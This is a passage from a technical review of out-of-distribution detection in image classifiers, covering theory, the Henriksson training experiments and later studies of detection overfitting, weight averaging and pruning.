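To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise and always found an $\alpha$ that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The smallest such $\alpha$ had a median of 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN. Scaling by that much pushes most inputs past the maximum pixel value. But when the researchers moved the scaled inputs back into the valid range, both networks still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%.

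The theorem concerns inputs infinitely far away, but real pictures have bounded pixel values, so it does not determine how confident a network will be about a camera picture, such as one of a fox or a house number. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network gave an average top probability of 94.9% to its test pictures, 80.0% to SVHN pictures and 76.4% to CIFAR-100 pictures. The last two figures are too high for pictures that belong to none of the network's classes, but the AUROC was about 85% on both sets.

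Hein and colleagues then trained a network to have low confidence on noise and on the worst nearby variations of it they could find. This raised AUROC on SVHN from 85.0% to 98.1% but left it at about 85% on CIFAR-100, whose images are much closer to the CIFAR-10 training data. The theorem still applied to the new network, which reached 99.9% confidence on scaled noise at a median $\alpha$ of 45.3.

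The theorem applies to any weights that satisfy its condition, before training as well as after, so it doesn't predict that overfitting makes the problem worse either. Long training can make the weights larger, as Soudry and colleagues showed, and larger weights in the last layer bring the region of extreme confidence closer. But doubling the last layer's weights and offsets doubles every lead, for inliers as well as outliers. With two classes, the top probability depends only on the size of the lead, so the pictures stay ranked in the same order. The classifier can therefore become much more overconfident with no change in AUROC. With more classes, the order of some pictures can change.

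### Features that inliers and outliers share

Training makes detection worse only if it moves outliers relative to inliers, and stretching the logits is not enough to do this. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could happen when a large network continues to train after fitting its training data. The network starts to memorise, they propose, and so picks up weak, noisy features that also occur in outliers. They built a small linear model to show how such features could worsen detection.

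In the model, an inlier belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and consists of $d+1$ numbers. The first is a feature specific to inliers, with mean $y$. The other $d$ are weak features with mean $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small. All have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An outlier has a hidden sign $q$, also $+1$ or $-1$. Its weak features have mean $q\eta$, like those of an inlier with $y=q$, but its first feature has mean zero.

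The best possible classifier for the inliers weights each feature by its mean:

$$f(x)=x_1+\eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i,$$

and chooses the class by the sign of $f$. The detector accepts an input if $|f|$ exceeds a threshold $\delta$, so it treats a score near zero as foreign.

Both error rates follow from the mean and the variance of $f$. For an inlier of class $+1$, the first feature contributes 1 to the mean and each weak feature contributes $\eta\cdot\eta$, for a total of $1+d\eta^2$. The variance is $\sigma^2(1+d\eta^2)$. The classifier is wrong when $f$ falls below zero, which happens with probability

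$$R_{\text{in}}=\Pr\left\{Z>\frac{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}{\sigma}\right\},$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. An outlier with $q=+1$ has the same variance but a mean of only $d\eta^2$, because its first feature contributes nothing. The detector accepts it when $f$ is above $\delta$ or below $-\delta$:

$$R_{\text{out}}=\Pr\left\{Z>\frac{\delta-d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right\}+\Pr\left\{Z>\frac{\delta+d\eta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right\}.$$

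As $d$ grows, the first risk falls and the second rises. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$, and conclude that fairly few shared features give the better trade-off. The figures below use the same values but were calculated from the model rather than taken from the paper.

| Shared features $d$ | Classification error | Outliers accepted, threshold 2 | Inliers rejected, threshold 2 | Outliers accepted when the detector keeps 95% of inliers | AUROC |
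|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 5% | 84% | 92% | 64% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 26% | 50% | 89% | 67% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 89% | 5% | 89% | 61% |

When the number of shared features increases from 10,000 to 50,000, the classification error falls to less than a tenth of its earlier value, while outlier acceptance at a threshold of 2 more than triples. The shared features also raise the scores of inliers, and at 10,000 features this threshold rejects half of all valid inputs, so an engineer would reset it. With the threshold set to keep 95% of inliers, the detector accepts about 89% of outliers at either number of features, so better classification no longer comes with worse rejection.

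AUROC still falls from 67% to 61%. The mean score of inliers stays exactly 1 higher than that of outliers of the same sign, but the standard deviation grows from 1.4 to 2.4, so the two groups overlap more. AUROC would approach 50% as the number of shared features kept growing. It is also lower with no shared features than with 10,000, because the detector ignores the sign of the score. This loses information when scores are close to zero, and a moderate number of shared features moves them away from zero.

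The model also makes the strong assumption that the weak features of an outlier all point towards the same class. A foreign object might well have some background textures typical of one class and some typical of the other. If each weak feature of an outlier had its own random sign, their contributions would mostly cancel and outliers would have scores centred on zero. In the modified model, AUROC would then rise from about 73% with 10,000 shared features to 92% with 50,000. So shared features hurt the detector when they make an outlier look consistently like one class, and can help it otherwise.

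Cheng and colleagues go on to show that a penalty on the weights can remove the shared features. The method, known as LASSO, fits the labels by least squares but adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights to the loss:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\left(w^{\top}\tfrac{x}{\sigma}-y\right)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|\right].$$

Setting the derivative to zero, they find that the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from every weight but never takes a weight below zero. The special feature keeps a weight of $1-\lambda$, and each shared feature keeps $\eta-\lambda$, or zero if $\lambda$ is at least $\eta$. With $\lambda=\eta=0.01$, the weights of all the shared features become zero and the special feature loses only 1% of its weight. They use this result to motivate pruning, the removal of small weights from a real network.

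The proof wrongly treats the average of $xx^{\top}/\sigma^2$ as the identity matrix, when the class means add another term. With that term included and $\sigma=1$, the shared features already vanish at a penalty of about 0.005, so the main point still holds. It is less clear that removing these features helps. Removing all 50,000 takes the classifier from the last row of the table almost exactly to the first. At a threshold of 2, outlier acceptance falls from 89% to about 4%, but the detector now rejects 84% of inliers. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers, the detector accepts slightly more outliers than before, even though AUROC improves by about two points.

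The model also does not cover memorisation. Its classifier is optimal for the true distribution of inliers, so it has no training examples to memorise and no gap between training and test error. It uses the shared features because they help to classify new inliers. The harm in the model therefore comes from shared features alone. Cheng and colleagues separately claim that late training causes a network to rely on such features, and this claim needs evidence from real networks, such as the training curves they recorded.

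### What a detector can learn from inliers alone

In all these arguments, the classifier learns from inliers and the outcome depends on outliers that it has never seen. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any algorithm can succeed under this handicap. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled inliers and returns a rule that classifies or rejects each input. Let $R_D(h)$ be the expected loss of rule $h$ when inliers and outliers arrive as a mixture $D$. Detection is learnable for a family of such mixtures if

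$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_D(h)\right]\le\epsilon(n),\qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every mixture in the family, where $\mathcal H$ is the set of rules available to the algorithm. In other words, the algorithm has to get close to the best available rule with enough inliers, whichever of the permitted outliers turn up.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the family contains every possible mixture and the set of rules offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. The problem arises because inliers and outliers can overlap. Suppose that 10% of inliers and 50% of outliers fall in the same region of the input space, and that both kinds of error are equally bad. Accepting inputs from that region is better if outliers make up less than one sixth of the stream, and rejecting them is better if the share is higher. A sample of inliers contains no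 information about that share.

Learning can fail even without overlap. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, an algorithm can learn whenever its set of rules has a finite VC dimension. Fang and colleagues show that a finite VC dimension isn't enough for outlier detection, although they conjectured that it would be if the set always contained a perfect rule.

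Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved the conjecture with a simple set of rules whose VC dimension is only 1. Each rule accepts all numbers between 0 and 1 except one. However many valid numbers the algorithm has seen, infinitely many others remain, and any of them could be the outlier. They also proved that if half of all inputs are outliers, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of at least 25% for some pair of inlier and outlier distributions that don't overlap.

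For detectors based on MSP, ODIN or energy, Fang and colleagues find that a suitable fully connected network can learn to handle all non-overlapping outliers if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures with 256 levels per colour, so a guarantee that holds as the number of examples grows without limit is of little practical use.

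Fang and colleagues show that, with a single known class and finitely many inputs, outlier detection is learnable only if the set of rules the network can represent contains almost every possible rule. They take this to mean that detecting arbitrary outliers requires a large-capacity model. In Cheng and colleagues' account, excess capacity lets the network pick up harmful shared features. The two claims are compatible because the first is about which rules a network could represent and the second is about which one it learns in training.

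The outlook is better if every outlier is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible inlier. A detector can then accept exactly those inputs that lie within $\tau$ of some training example. It will never accept an outlier, and its false rejection rate falls towards zero as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this works for any distribution of inliers, but a single number of examples is enough for every distribution only if the inliers occupy a region of limited size. The method resembles the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues, for which Fang and colleagues also give a guarantee under similar conditions.

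That number can be enormous. Covering a line of length 1 with intervals that reach 0.1 to either side takes five intervals. Covering a ten-dimensional cube this way takes $5^{10}$ boxes, or nearly ten million, and a small colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions. A distance-based detector therefore depends on the classifier to compress pictures into features where inliers fill little space and outliers lie far from them. Training determines those features, and we can't tell from the guarantee whether longer training moves outliers closer to the inliers or further away.

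Outliers near the inliers are harder to detect, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether detecting them is feasible. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer it for inliers and outliers that do not overlap. If there is a known limit on how abruptly either group's probability density can change, few outliers can lie very close to typical inliers, and detection becomes learnable. Nobody knows whether real pictures satisfy such a limit, and a classifier trained on inliers cannot check it for the outliers. Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. For the same reason, further training could make a network better at rejecting house numbers but worse at rejecting unfamiliar animals, and none of these theorems rules that out.

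## Rejection rates measured during training: the Henriksson experiments

In theory, longer training can either help or harm a detector, so researchers have to test detectors on a network while they train it. Jens Henriksson, an engineer at the Swedish consultancy Semcon and a doctoral student at Chalmers University of Technology, led two such studies with automotive safety in mind.

ISO 21448 is a safety standard for road-vehicle hazards that occur even when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking one object for another. Henriksson and colleagues argue that following the standard should lead to a requirement for a detector, which they call a supervisor. In *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) write that a rejection would switch the car to a fallback program without machine learning, which could pass conventional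 certification. They proposed test cases and metrics for supervisors but did not settle whether overfitting affects supervisors. In *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, Henriksson (2023) recalls that the team noticed an effect of overfitting during those experiments and designed the next study to investigate it.

### Two networks, each trained in three ways

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2021) describes the study that the team had presented at a conference in 2019. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10. VGG16 is a simple chain of 16 layers, while DenseNet contains blocks in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers. They trained each network in three separate runs of 300 epochs. The plain run used unaltered images. The augmented run altered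 them at random with noise, rotations, shifts or crops, which usually reduces overfitting. The last run kept these alterations but used a learning rate (which sets the size of the changes to the weights) that started ten times higher and changed after epochs 100 and 200.

The researchers saved the weights every tenth epoch, although their abstract says they tested after each epoch, and also kept the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. They then applied MSP and OpenMax to the saved networks, with the 10,000 validation pictures of Tiny ImageNet as outliers. These are the results for the most accurate checkpoint of each run:

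| Network and training | Test accuracy | Loss | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, OpenMax | Outliers missed, MSP | Outliers missed, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.0062 | 80.5% | 80.8% | 45 | 41 |
| VGG16, augmented | 91.2% | 0.0033 | 84.5% | 85.3% | 15 | 12 |
| VGG16, augmented, variable rate | 92.0% | 0.0037 | 81.4% | 84.0% | 105 | 97 |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.0041 | 82.4% | 83.3% | 15 | 23 |
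| DenseNet, augmented | 93.1% | 0.0025 | 84.8% | 85.6% | 24 | 35 |
| DenseNet, augmented, variable rate | 94.6% | 0.0023 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 49 | 55 |

The last two columns give the number of outliers, out of 10,000, that the detector still accepts when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of inliers. These counts correct for two column headings that seem to be swapped in the published table. The column headed as precision when the detector catches 95% of outliers contains values below 1.1%. With equal numbers of inliers and outliers, that precision cannot be below 48.7%, even if the detector rejects every inlier. The neighbouring column, headed as the share of missed outliers, contains values between 55% and 80%, which would suit the precision.

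Henriksson and colleagues found an almost linear relation between test accuracy and AUROC across all the checkpoints. They conclude that techniques that help a network generalise also help the detector. VGG16 is an exception among the best checkpoints. The variable learning rate raised its accuracy by less than one point, but its AUROC fell by 3.0 points with MSP and 1.3 points with OpenMax.

In these six runs, the loss, presumably measured on the test pictures, tracks AUROC more closely than accuracy does. For each network and each detector, the run with the lowest loss has the highest AUROC, and the run with the highest loss has the lowest. VGG16's loss rose slightly with the variable learning rate, although its accuracy improved. Three runs per network are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that test loss may help identify a worse detector when accuracy doesn't.

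Whether and when the six runs overfitted depends on how overfitting is defined. Training and test losses began to diverge after ten epochs, but the most accurate checkpoint always came between epochs 284 and 298, so accuracy did not go into a lasting decline in any run. Henriksson and colleagues date the start of overfitting to the first change of learning rate in the third type of run, when performance on the test pictures got worse.

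### Overconfidence or shared classes?

The case against overfitting in the two-network study rests mainly on Henriksson and colleagues' observation that the most accurate checkpoints missed the most outliers. They say this happens because fine-tuned networks become overconfident on pictures unlike their training data, and because some Tiny ImageNet pictures resemble the training classes.

Overconfidence, a fault of the network, could explain the increase from 15 to 105 missed outliers for VGG16, but so could better recognition of pictures that have a valid CIFAR-10 label. Tiny ImageNet shares some classes with CIFAR-10, and a better classifier should be more confident about pictures from those classes. Tiny ImageNet has 10,000 validation pictures in 200 classes, an average of 50 per class, so the 90 additional misses are fewer than the pictures in two classes. Sorting the missed pictures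 by class would help to tell the two explanations apart, but Henriksson and colleagues report no such breakdown.

The threshold is also far from any practical setting, because a car that rejected 95% of valid pictures would hardly use its classifier. Henriksson and colleagues suggest that this miss rate matters more than AUROC for safety-critical applications. But it counts only the few outliers that score as more familiar than nearly all the inliers, so it shows little about thresholds at which the system would still be useful.

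They also cite falling coverage as a sign that overfitting harms the detector. But they measured coverage with CBPL, which tends to fall as a classifier improves, so the drop is not good evidence of a worse detector. Henriksson later called this tendency a major drawback of CBPL.

### Four networks and three kinds of outlier

For the extended study, Henriksson and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10: VGG16, the 121-layer DenseNet, and two Wide ResNets with 28 and 40 layers (WRN-28 and WRN-40). A Wide ResNet has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and these two were ten times as wide as the standard design. All four networks trained for 200 epochs with random crops and flips, and the learning rate fell by a factor of ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. *On Improving Validity of Deep Neural Networks in Safety Critical Applications* (Henriksson, 2020) gives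 300 epochs for the same experiment. Saving every tenth epoch plus the best checkpoint produced 21 versions of each network, or 84 in all.

The researchers added ODIN to the two earlier detectors. The outliers were 10,000 pictures each from Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, and 10,000 images of random Gaussian noise. In this table, each cell lists the results for MSP, ODIN and OpenMax in that order, for the checkpoint with the best test accuracy:

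| Network | Outliers | AUROC (%) | Inliers rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers (%) | Coverage at original accuracy, CBPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.7 / 87.4 / 84.8 | 57.2 / 55.8 / 67.1 | 38.0 / 43.3 / 32.5 |
| | SVHN | 95.3 / 97.2 / 93.2 | 12.8 / 10.4 / 12.0 | 49.5 / 52.0 / 49.3 |
| | Noise | 99.0 / 95.5 / 95.2 | 3.3 / 7.7 / 9.5 | 51.9 / 51.8 / 45.2 |
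| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 84.9 / 86.5 / 83.5 | 59.7 / 61.0 / 72.3 | 41.2 / 45.2 / 36.7 |
| | SVHN | 89.3 / 88.2 / 85.4 | 31.4 / 45.4 / 66.9 | 46.3 / 47.0 / 41.8 |
| | Noise | 33.0 / 5.5 / 6.0 | 97.7 / 99.8 / 99.6 | 8.9 / 8.2 / 7.0 |
| WRN-28 | Tiny ImageNet | 87.6 / 89.1 / 87.5 | 46.3 / 48.1 / 51.8 | 41.7 / 43.7 / 40.0 |
| | SVHN | 88.8 / 83.5 / 84.4 | 26.7 / 41.6 / 43.3 | 44.7 / 41.0 / 38.7 |
| | Noise | 97.7 / 99.8 / 95.6 | 4.0 / 0.5 / 8.5 | 51.8 / 52.9 / 48.1 |
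| WRN-40 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.5 / 87.8 / 85.4 | 58.1 / 62.9 / 70.7 | 39.5 / 43.3 / 34.0 |
| | SVHN | 89.5 / 89.4 / 86.5 | 28.0 / 34.4 / 49.2 | 44.9 / 46.2 / 39.8 |
| | Noise | 83.8 / 83.5 / 87.5 | 23.5 / 26.7 / 19.7 | 44.7 / 45.2 / 46.3 |

A method that detects one kind of outlier well may detect another poorly. WRN-28 with ODIN has the highest AUROC on both Tiny ImageNet and noise, but the lowest on SVHN. Henriksson and colleagues judge DenseNet-121 the best network overall, although the two Wide ResNets classified the test images slightly more accurately.

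The ranking of the detectors also depends on the metric. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has a higher AUROC than MSP for all four networks. But when both detectors catch 95% of the outliers, ODIN rejects more inliers than MSP for three of the four. An engineer who needed to catch 95% of the outliers would do better with MSP, the simpler detector, on those three networks.

ODIN and OpenMax had an advantage in these tests because the researchers tuned their settings, while MSP has no such settings to tune. For ODIN, they compared 168 combinations of temperature and pixel shift. For OpenMax, they compared 50 combinations of how many extreme distances to fit and how many top classes to revise. They kept the combination with the best average AUROC for each method, apparently using the same three outlier sets as in the final test. This probably makes the results for ODIN and OpenMax somewhat optimistic.

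### Why OpenMax lost its lead

OpenMax had a higher AUROC than MSP in five of the six runs in the two-network study. In the four-network study, MSP had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and outlier set.

Henriksson and colleagues blame the way they used OpenMax. Its designers meant it to reject a picture when the extra "unknown" class is the most probable. The four-network study instead scored every picture by one minus its highest probability and tried all thresholds. If OpenMax gives "unknown" a probability of 90% and "unknown" counts as one of the classes, the score is only 0.1 and the picture looks familiar. If "unknown" doesn't count, the score leaves out the most direct evidence that the picture is unfamiliar. The two-network study also rejected any picture for which "unknown" was the most probable class, but the published rule for the four-network study has no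 such step.

This explanation may be incomplete, because the earlier study's AUROC also covers all thresholds. The training method probably matters too. All the networks in the four-network study were trained with augmentation and a falling learning rate. The most similar DenseNet run in the earlier study was the one in which MSP led, by 1.5 points. MSP's lead with DenseNet-121 was 1.9 points.

VGG16 seems to contradict this, since OpenMax beat MSP by 2.5 points in the corresponding run. However, the published rows for the two detectors may be swapped in that run. In the other five runs, OpenMax has higher coverage and a larger area under the precision-recall curve than MSP, but lower precision when it catches 95% of outliers. In this run, all three differences are reversed. If the rows are swapped, MSP did better in both runs with the variable learning rate, and the two studies agree much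 more closely than they seem to.

Tuning may also have contributed. In the earlier study, which used Tiny ImageNet as its only outlier set, the researchers searched for the best settings in 1,000 runs on a single checkpoint, then used those settings for every epoch. In the four-network study, the settings also had to work for house numbers and noise.

### How many valid pictures does a detector cost?

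Henriksson and colleagues report that most CBPL values for Tiny ImageNet lie between 38% and 43.5%, and that the detectors therefore wrongly reject 13–24% of inliers. At 38% coverage, the system accepts 7,600 of the 20,000 test images. If all 7,600 are inliers, it has wrongly rejected 2,400 of the 10,000 inliers, or 24%.

But some of the accepted pictures are outliers, so the real loss must be higher. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, up to 5% of the accepted pictures can be errors at this threshold, and all of those errors could be outliers. In that case, there would be 380 accepted outliers and the loss would be 27.8%. The range of 13–24% is therefore a lower bound even if the coverage figures are right. It also leaves out the OpenMax results for DenseNet-121, VGG16 and WRN-40, for which the same calculation gives losses of 27–35%.

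The false rejection rates in the same table suggest a much greater loss. DenseNet-121 with MSP rejects 57.2% of inliers when it catches 95% of Tiny ImageNet outliers, so it accepts 4,278 inliers and 500 outliers. Even if it labels all those inliers correctly, its accuracy on accepted pictures is 89.5%. According to Henriksson, all the networks reached an error rate of 8% or less on inliers, so their original accuracy was at least 92%. Unless the ROC curve has a very unusual shape, the detector needs an even stricter threshold to regain that accuracy, and loses well over half of the inliers.

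An earlier measurement supports the higher estimate. When Henriksson and colleagues first tested MSP on a VGG16 network with the same image sets, they found an AUROC of 85.7% and a CBPL of 22.6%, so at least 55% of inliers were lost. In the four-network study, VGG16 with MSP has nearly the same AUROC but a CBPL of 41.2%. Some coverage values in that study also exceed the maximum its definitions allow, as noted earlier. The figure of 13–24% is therefore probably far too low for a system that must keep its original accuracy with equal numbers of inliers and outliers.

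### Accuracy, checkpoints and chance

Over the whole of training, AUROC on Tiny ImageNet rose almost linearly with test accuracy, as in the two-network study. The pattern was weaker on SVHN, where the worst results improved with accuracy but the rest varied widely. AUROC on noise had no clear relation to test accuracy.

Much of the rise on Tiny ImageNet comes from comparing poorly trained networks with well-trained ones, since accuracy ranged from roughly 70% to 95%. A network that still confuses cats with trucks has probably not learned features that would help it detect a foreign object. An engineer can't use the correlation to decide whether to stop training at epoch 150 or continue to epoch 200, when accuracy may differ by only a fraction of a point.

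Among the most accurate networks, accuracy was a poor guide to how well a network rejected outliers. Henriksson and colleagues report that among networks within a tenth of a point of each other in accuracy, AUROC varied by up to 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20 points on SVHN. Networks above 95% accuracy rejected between 45% and 72% of inliers when set to catch 95% of Tiny ImageNet outliers. Nothing in the training records indicated which networks would reject outliers well.

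The finite number of test pictures cannot explain such differences, so the networks really did differ in how well they separated these sets of pictures. With 10,000 inliers and 10,000 outliers, the standard error of AUROC is at most about half a point. For the same reason, generating new noise images for each test is unlikely to have caused the scattered results on noise, although the researchers suggest it did.

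However, these spreads include results from different architectures, detectors and checkpoints, so they don't measure how much one detector's results change during the training of one network. Outdated settings may also have hurt ODIN and OpenMax at some checkpoints. Henriksson concludes in his doctoral thesis that engineers must retune a detector for every new version of the network. But outdated settings don't explain the variation in MSP, which has nothing to tune.

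Chance in training is another possible cause. The order of the pictures and the initial weights are random, so two runs with the same method give different networks. Henriksson and colleagues acknowledge this but report no repeated runs of the same network with the same training method. They hoped that testing every tenth epoch would reveal the effect of small changes in the weights. But checkpoints from one run share their initial weights and training history, so they can't show whether a new run would rank the networks the same way. The two-network study has the same limitation, because its three runs per network each used a different training method.

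Henriksson's 2020 thesis includes an anecdote about how much training history can affect outlier detection. An attempt to reproduce another group's detector by following the training procedure in their paper produced a network that was about as accurate as theirs but far worse at detecting outliers. The other group had not disclosed that their network was pre-trained.

### The evidence that overfitting harms rejection

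The direct evidence in the four-network study comes from testing VGG16 on noise. The network's problem with rejecting noise was absent while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%, but appeared at later, more accurate checkpoints. Henriksson and colleagues attribute this problem to overfitting.

At the best checkpoint, AUROC with ODIN was 5.5%, so ODIN rated the noise as more familiar than the real photograph in 94.5% of pairs. The network clearly responded differently to the two, but the difference was the opposite of what the detector relies on. Henriksson and colleagues explain that the noise stimulated the network more strongly than the training pictures did. This would fit the theorem of Hein and colleagues that ReLU networks become extremely confident on inputs far from the training data.

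The noise was also unlike anything a camera would normally produce. Each pixel value came from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. If valid values run from 0 to 1 and the researchers did not clip the noise, about 62% of its values were outside that range. A simple input check could reject such images before they reached the classifier. The failure is still worrying, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle foreign objects on a road.

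Overfitting alone doesn't explain VGG16's result either. The other three networks trained on the same schedule and, according to the researchers, overfitted during roughly the same epochs, but at their best checkpoints they separated noise from photographs with AUROCs of 84% to 99.8%. Something about VGG16, or about this one run of it, must have contributed. The later checkpoints also differed from the earlier ones in accuracy and learning rate, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of overfitting.

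In his later doctoral thesis, Henriksson writes that the study showed detection deteriorating on all three outlier sets as soon as a network started to overfit. This is broader than the claim in the article, which links a decline to overfitting only for VGG16 on noise. For Tiny ImageNet and SVHN, the article describes a wide spread among the most accurate networks, which is different from a decline over time.

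According to the abstract of the journal version, one aim of the experiment was to find the point in training at which detectors begin to get worse, but the article does not name an epoch. Its graphs plot detection against test accuracy instead of training time, so the late checkpoints crowd together at the right-hand edge and a reader can't follow any single network from one epoch to the next. To detect a decline, researchers would need to plot AUROC by epoch for several runs of the same network, using outliers that share no classes with the training data.

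## Why detection can decline late in training, and attempts to prevent it

Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups trained networks for different lengths of time and measured how well the networks rejected outliers. All three observed detection overfitting, in which detection gets worse while accuracy on new inliers is still rising. Two groups also offered an explanation and a remedy.

### Detection as training gets longer

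Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) mainly compare detection methods in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, but they also tested the effect of training length. They trained 40-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 epochs, three networks for each length, and used SVHN as the outliers. Accuracy rose with every increase in epochs, but AUROC seemed to drop once training went beyond 200 epochs.

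The 21 networks were trained in separate runs, each with a cosine learning-rate schedule that ended at the last epoch, so a 200-epoch network had completed its schedule just as a 500-epoch network had. Henriksson and colleagues, by contrast, compared checkpoints within a run, where the later ones also had a lower learning rate. CIFAR-10 and SVHN share no classes, so the drop in detection can't come from better recognition of objects from the training classes among the outliers.

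This result comes from one architecture and one outlier set. AUROC varied much more than accuracy among networks trained for the same number of epochs, so with three networks per training length, the exact point where the decline begins is uncertain.

Cheng and colleagues tracked AUROC through a single run. They trained ResNet-18, a small network with shortcut connections, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and took the outliers from LSUN, a set of scene photographs. They divide the AUROC curve into three stages. In the first, training and test errors fall and AUROC rises. In the second, training error nears zero and test error keeps falling, but AUROC declines. In the third, test accuracy hardly changes while AUROC jumps up and down, so a neighbouring checkpoint may be much better or worse at detection. Detection performance with ODIN and the energy score also fluctuated.

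To investigate the fluctuation, Cheng and colleagues moved the finished network's weights a small distance in each of ten random directions and measured AUROC each time. They found that small changes in the weights could alter AUROC sharply. Late training also makes small changes to the weights, so this sensitivity may explain the jumps in the third stage, but it doesn't explain the decline in the second.

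In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a 101-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 several times, for 100 epochs each time. They tracked the energy score on three outlier sets, with the threshold set to accept 95% of inliers. Detection was already good at about epoch 60. After that, the network accepted more outliers, although the loss and the error were still falling on both training and test images.

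Zhu and colleagues claim that detection is always better at some earlier stage of training than at the end, and support this with results from four learning-rate schedules, a second architecture and CIFAR-100. Part of that evidence compares the best checkpoint of a run with the last one. This comparison is biased because, even if detection only fluctuated at random around a constant level, the best of 100 checkpoints would beat the last one 99 times out of 100. The CIFAR-10 curves are better evidence because they show detection getting worse over the final 40 epochs.

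Between epochs 60 and 100, the energy scores behind those curves shifted toward higher confidence for both inliers and outliers, and the two groups' scores overlapped more.

### Do the last images to be learned cause the decline?

Networks tend to learn typical images first and unusual ones later. Zhu and colleagues suspect that learning the unusual ones weakens detection. At epoch 60, the training images that their network still misclassified lay close to the boundary between classes, and many looked odd for their class. To classify these correctly as well, the network has to associate a class with features that most images in that class lack. The class then takes up more room in feature space, so an out-of-distribution image is more likely to fall inside it.

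This is close to the idea behind the Gaussian model of Cheng and colleagues, who also blame memorisation.

Zhu and colleagues tested their suspicion by starting from the network at epoch 60 and sorting the training images by loss. They then trained it further on either high-loss images, which they call atypical, or an equal number of typical, low-loss images. The samples had 200, 350 and 500 images for CIFAR-10, and 500, 800 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. In the smallest CIFAR-10 sample, the network had correctly classified only 7 of the 200 atypical images, but all 200 of the typical ones. Each cell below shows the share of outliers accepted after tuning on atypical images, followed by the share after tuning on typical ones.

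| Network and training set | Small sample (%) | Medium sample (%) | Large sample (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-10 | 62.1 / 60.0 | 55.1 / 52.8 | 59.3 / 58.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.4 / 59.9 | 68.6 / 65.5 | 66.8 / 52.3 |
| DenseNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 80.7 / 80.2 | 85.5 / 82.0 | 85.6 / 81.0 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89.6 / 86.5 | 85.6 / 79.7 | 86.9 / 80.0 |

Tuning on atypical images gave the worse result in all 12 comparisons, by between half a point and 14 points. This consistent difference does not establish that atypical images cause the decline in normal training.

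Tuning on a few hundred images seems harmful in itself. The DenseNet accepted 53–60% of outliers after tuning on typical CIFAR-10 images, compared with about 43% with the energy score after complete normal training. In normal training, the atypical images are also mixed with tens of thousands of others.

The two samples also differ in how much they change the weights. An image with a high loss produces a large update, while one the network already classifies confidently produces almost none. Atypical images would therefore move the network further from its epoch-60 state regardless of what they showed. A more direct test would be to leave the atypical images out of a complete training run and see whether the late decline disappears.

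Zhu and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it doesn't close this gap. They treat the network's ability to detect outliers as if it came from training on imaginary outliers, and derive a bound on how often the network accepts real ones. The bound falls as the imaginary outliers become more like the real ones, but they only assume that forgetting atypical images makes the two more alike.

They argue that the decline is not conventional overfitting, because the test loss was still falling when training ended. Learning the atypical images improved classification, as Feldman's theory of rare varieties predicts. Learning them may therefore help the network classify new inliers but make it worse at rejecting outliers. An engineer watching the test loss would have had no warning of the decline, unlike with the networks of Guo and colleagues and of Soudry and colleagues.

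### Averaging weights and removing them

Cheng and colleagues treat the fluctuation and the decline as separate problems, with a remedy for each. Against the fluctuation they average the weights over the later part of training. After a starting epoch $t_0$, they update the averaged weights $\bar\theta$ by

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=\tau\,\bar\theta_t+(1-\tau)\,\theta_{t+1},\qquad \tau=\frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}.$$

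The factor $\tau$ is zero at the first step, then 1/2, then 2/3, so every set of weights since $t_0$ counts equally in the average. If one weight takes the values 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9 in turn, its running average is 0.8, then 0.95, then 0.93. Averaging doesn't change the training and adds negligible computation.

The averaged network had a smoother AUROC curve, and small random changes to its weights did less harm. But its AUROC still declined late in training, presumably because the networks being averaged had all got worse.

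Against the decline, they prune the network in rounds:

1. Train the network briefly and save its weights.
2. Train it to the end.
3. Remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
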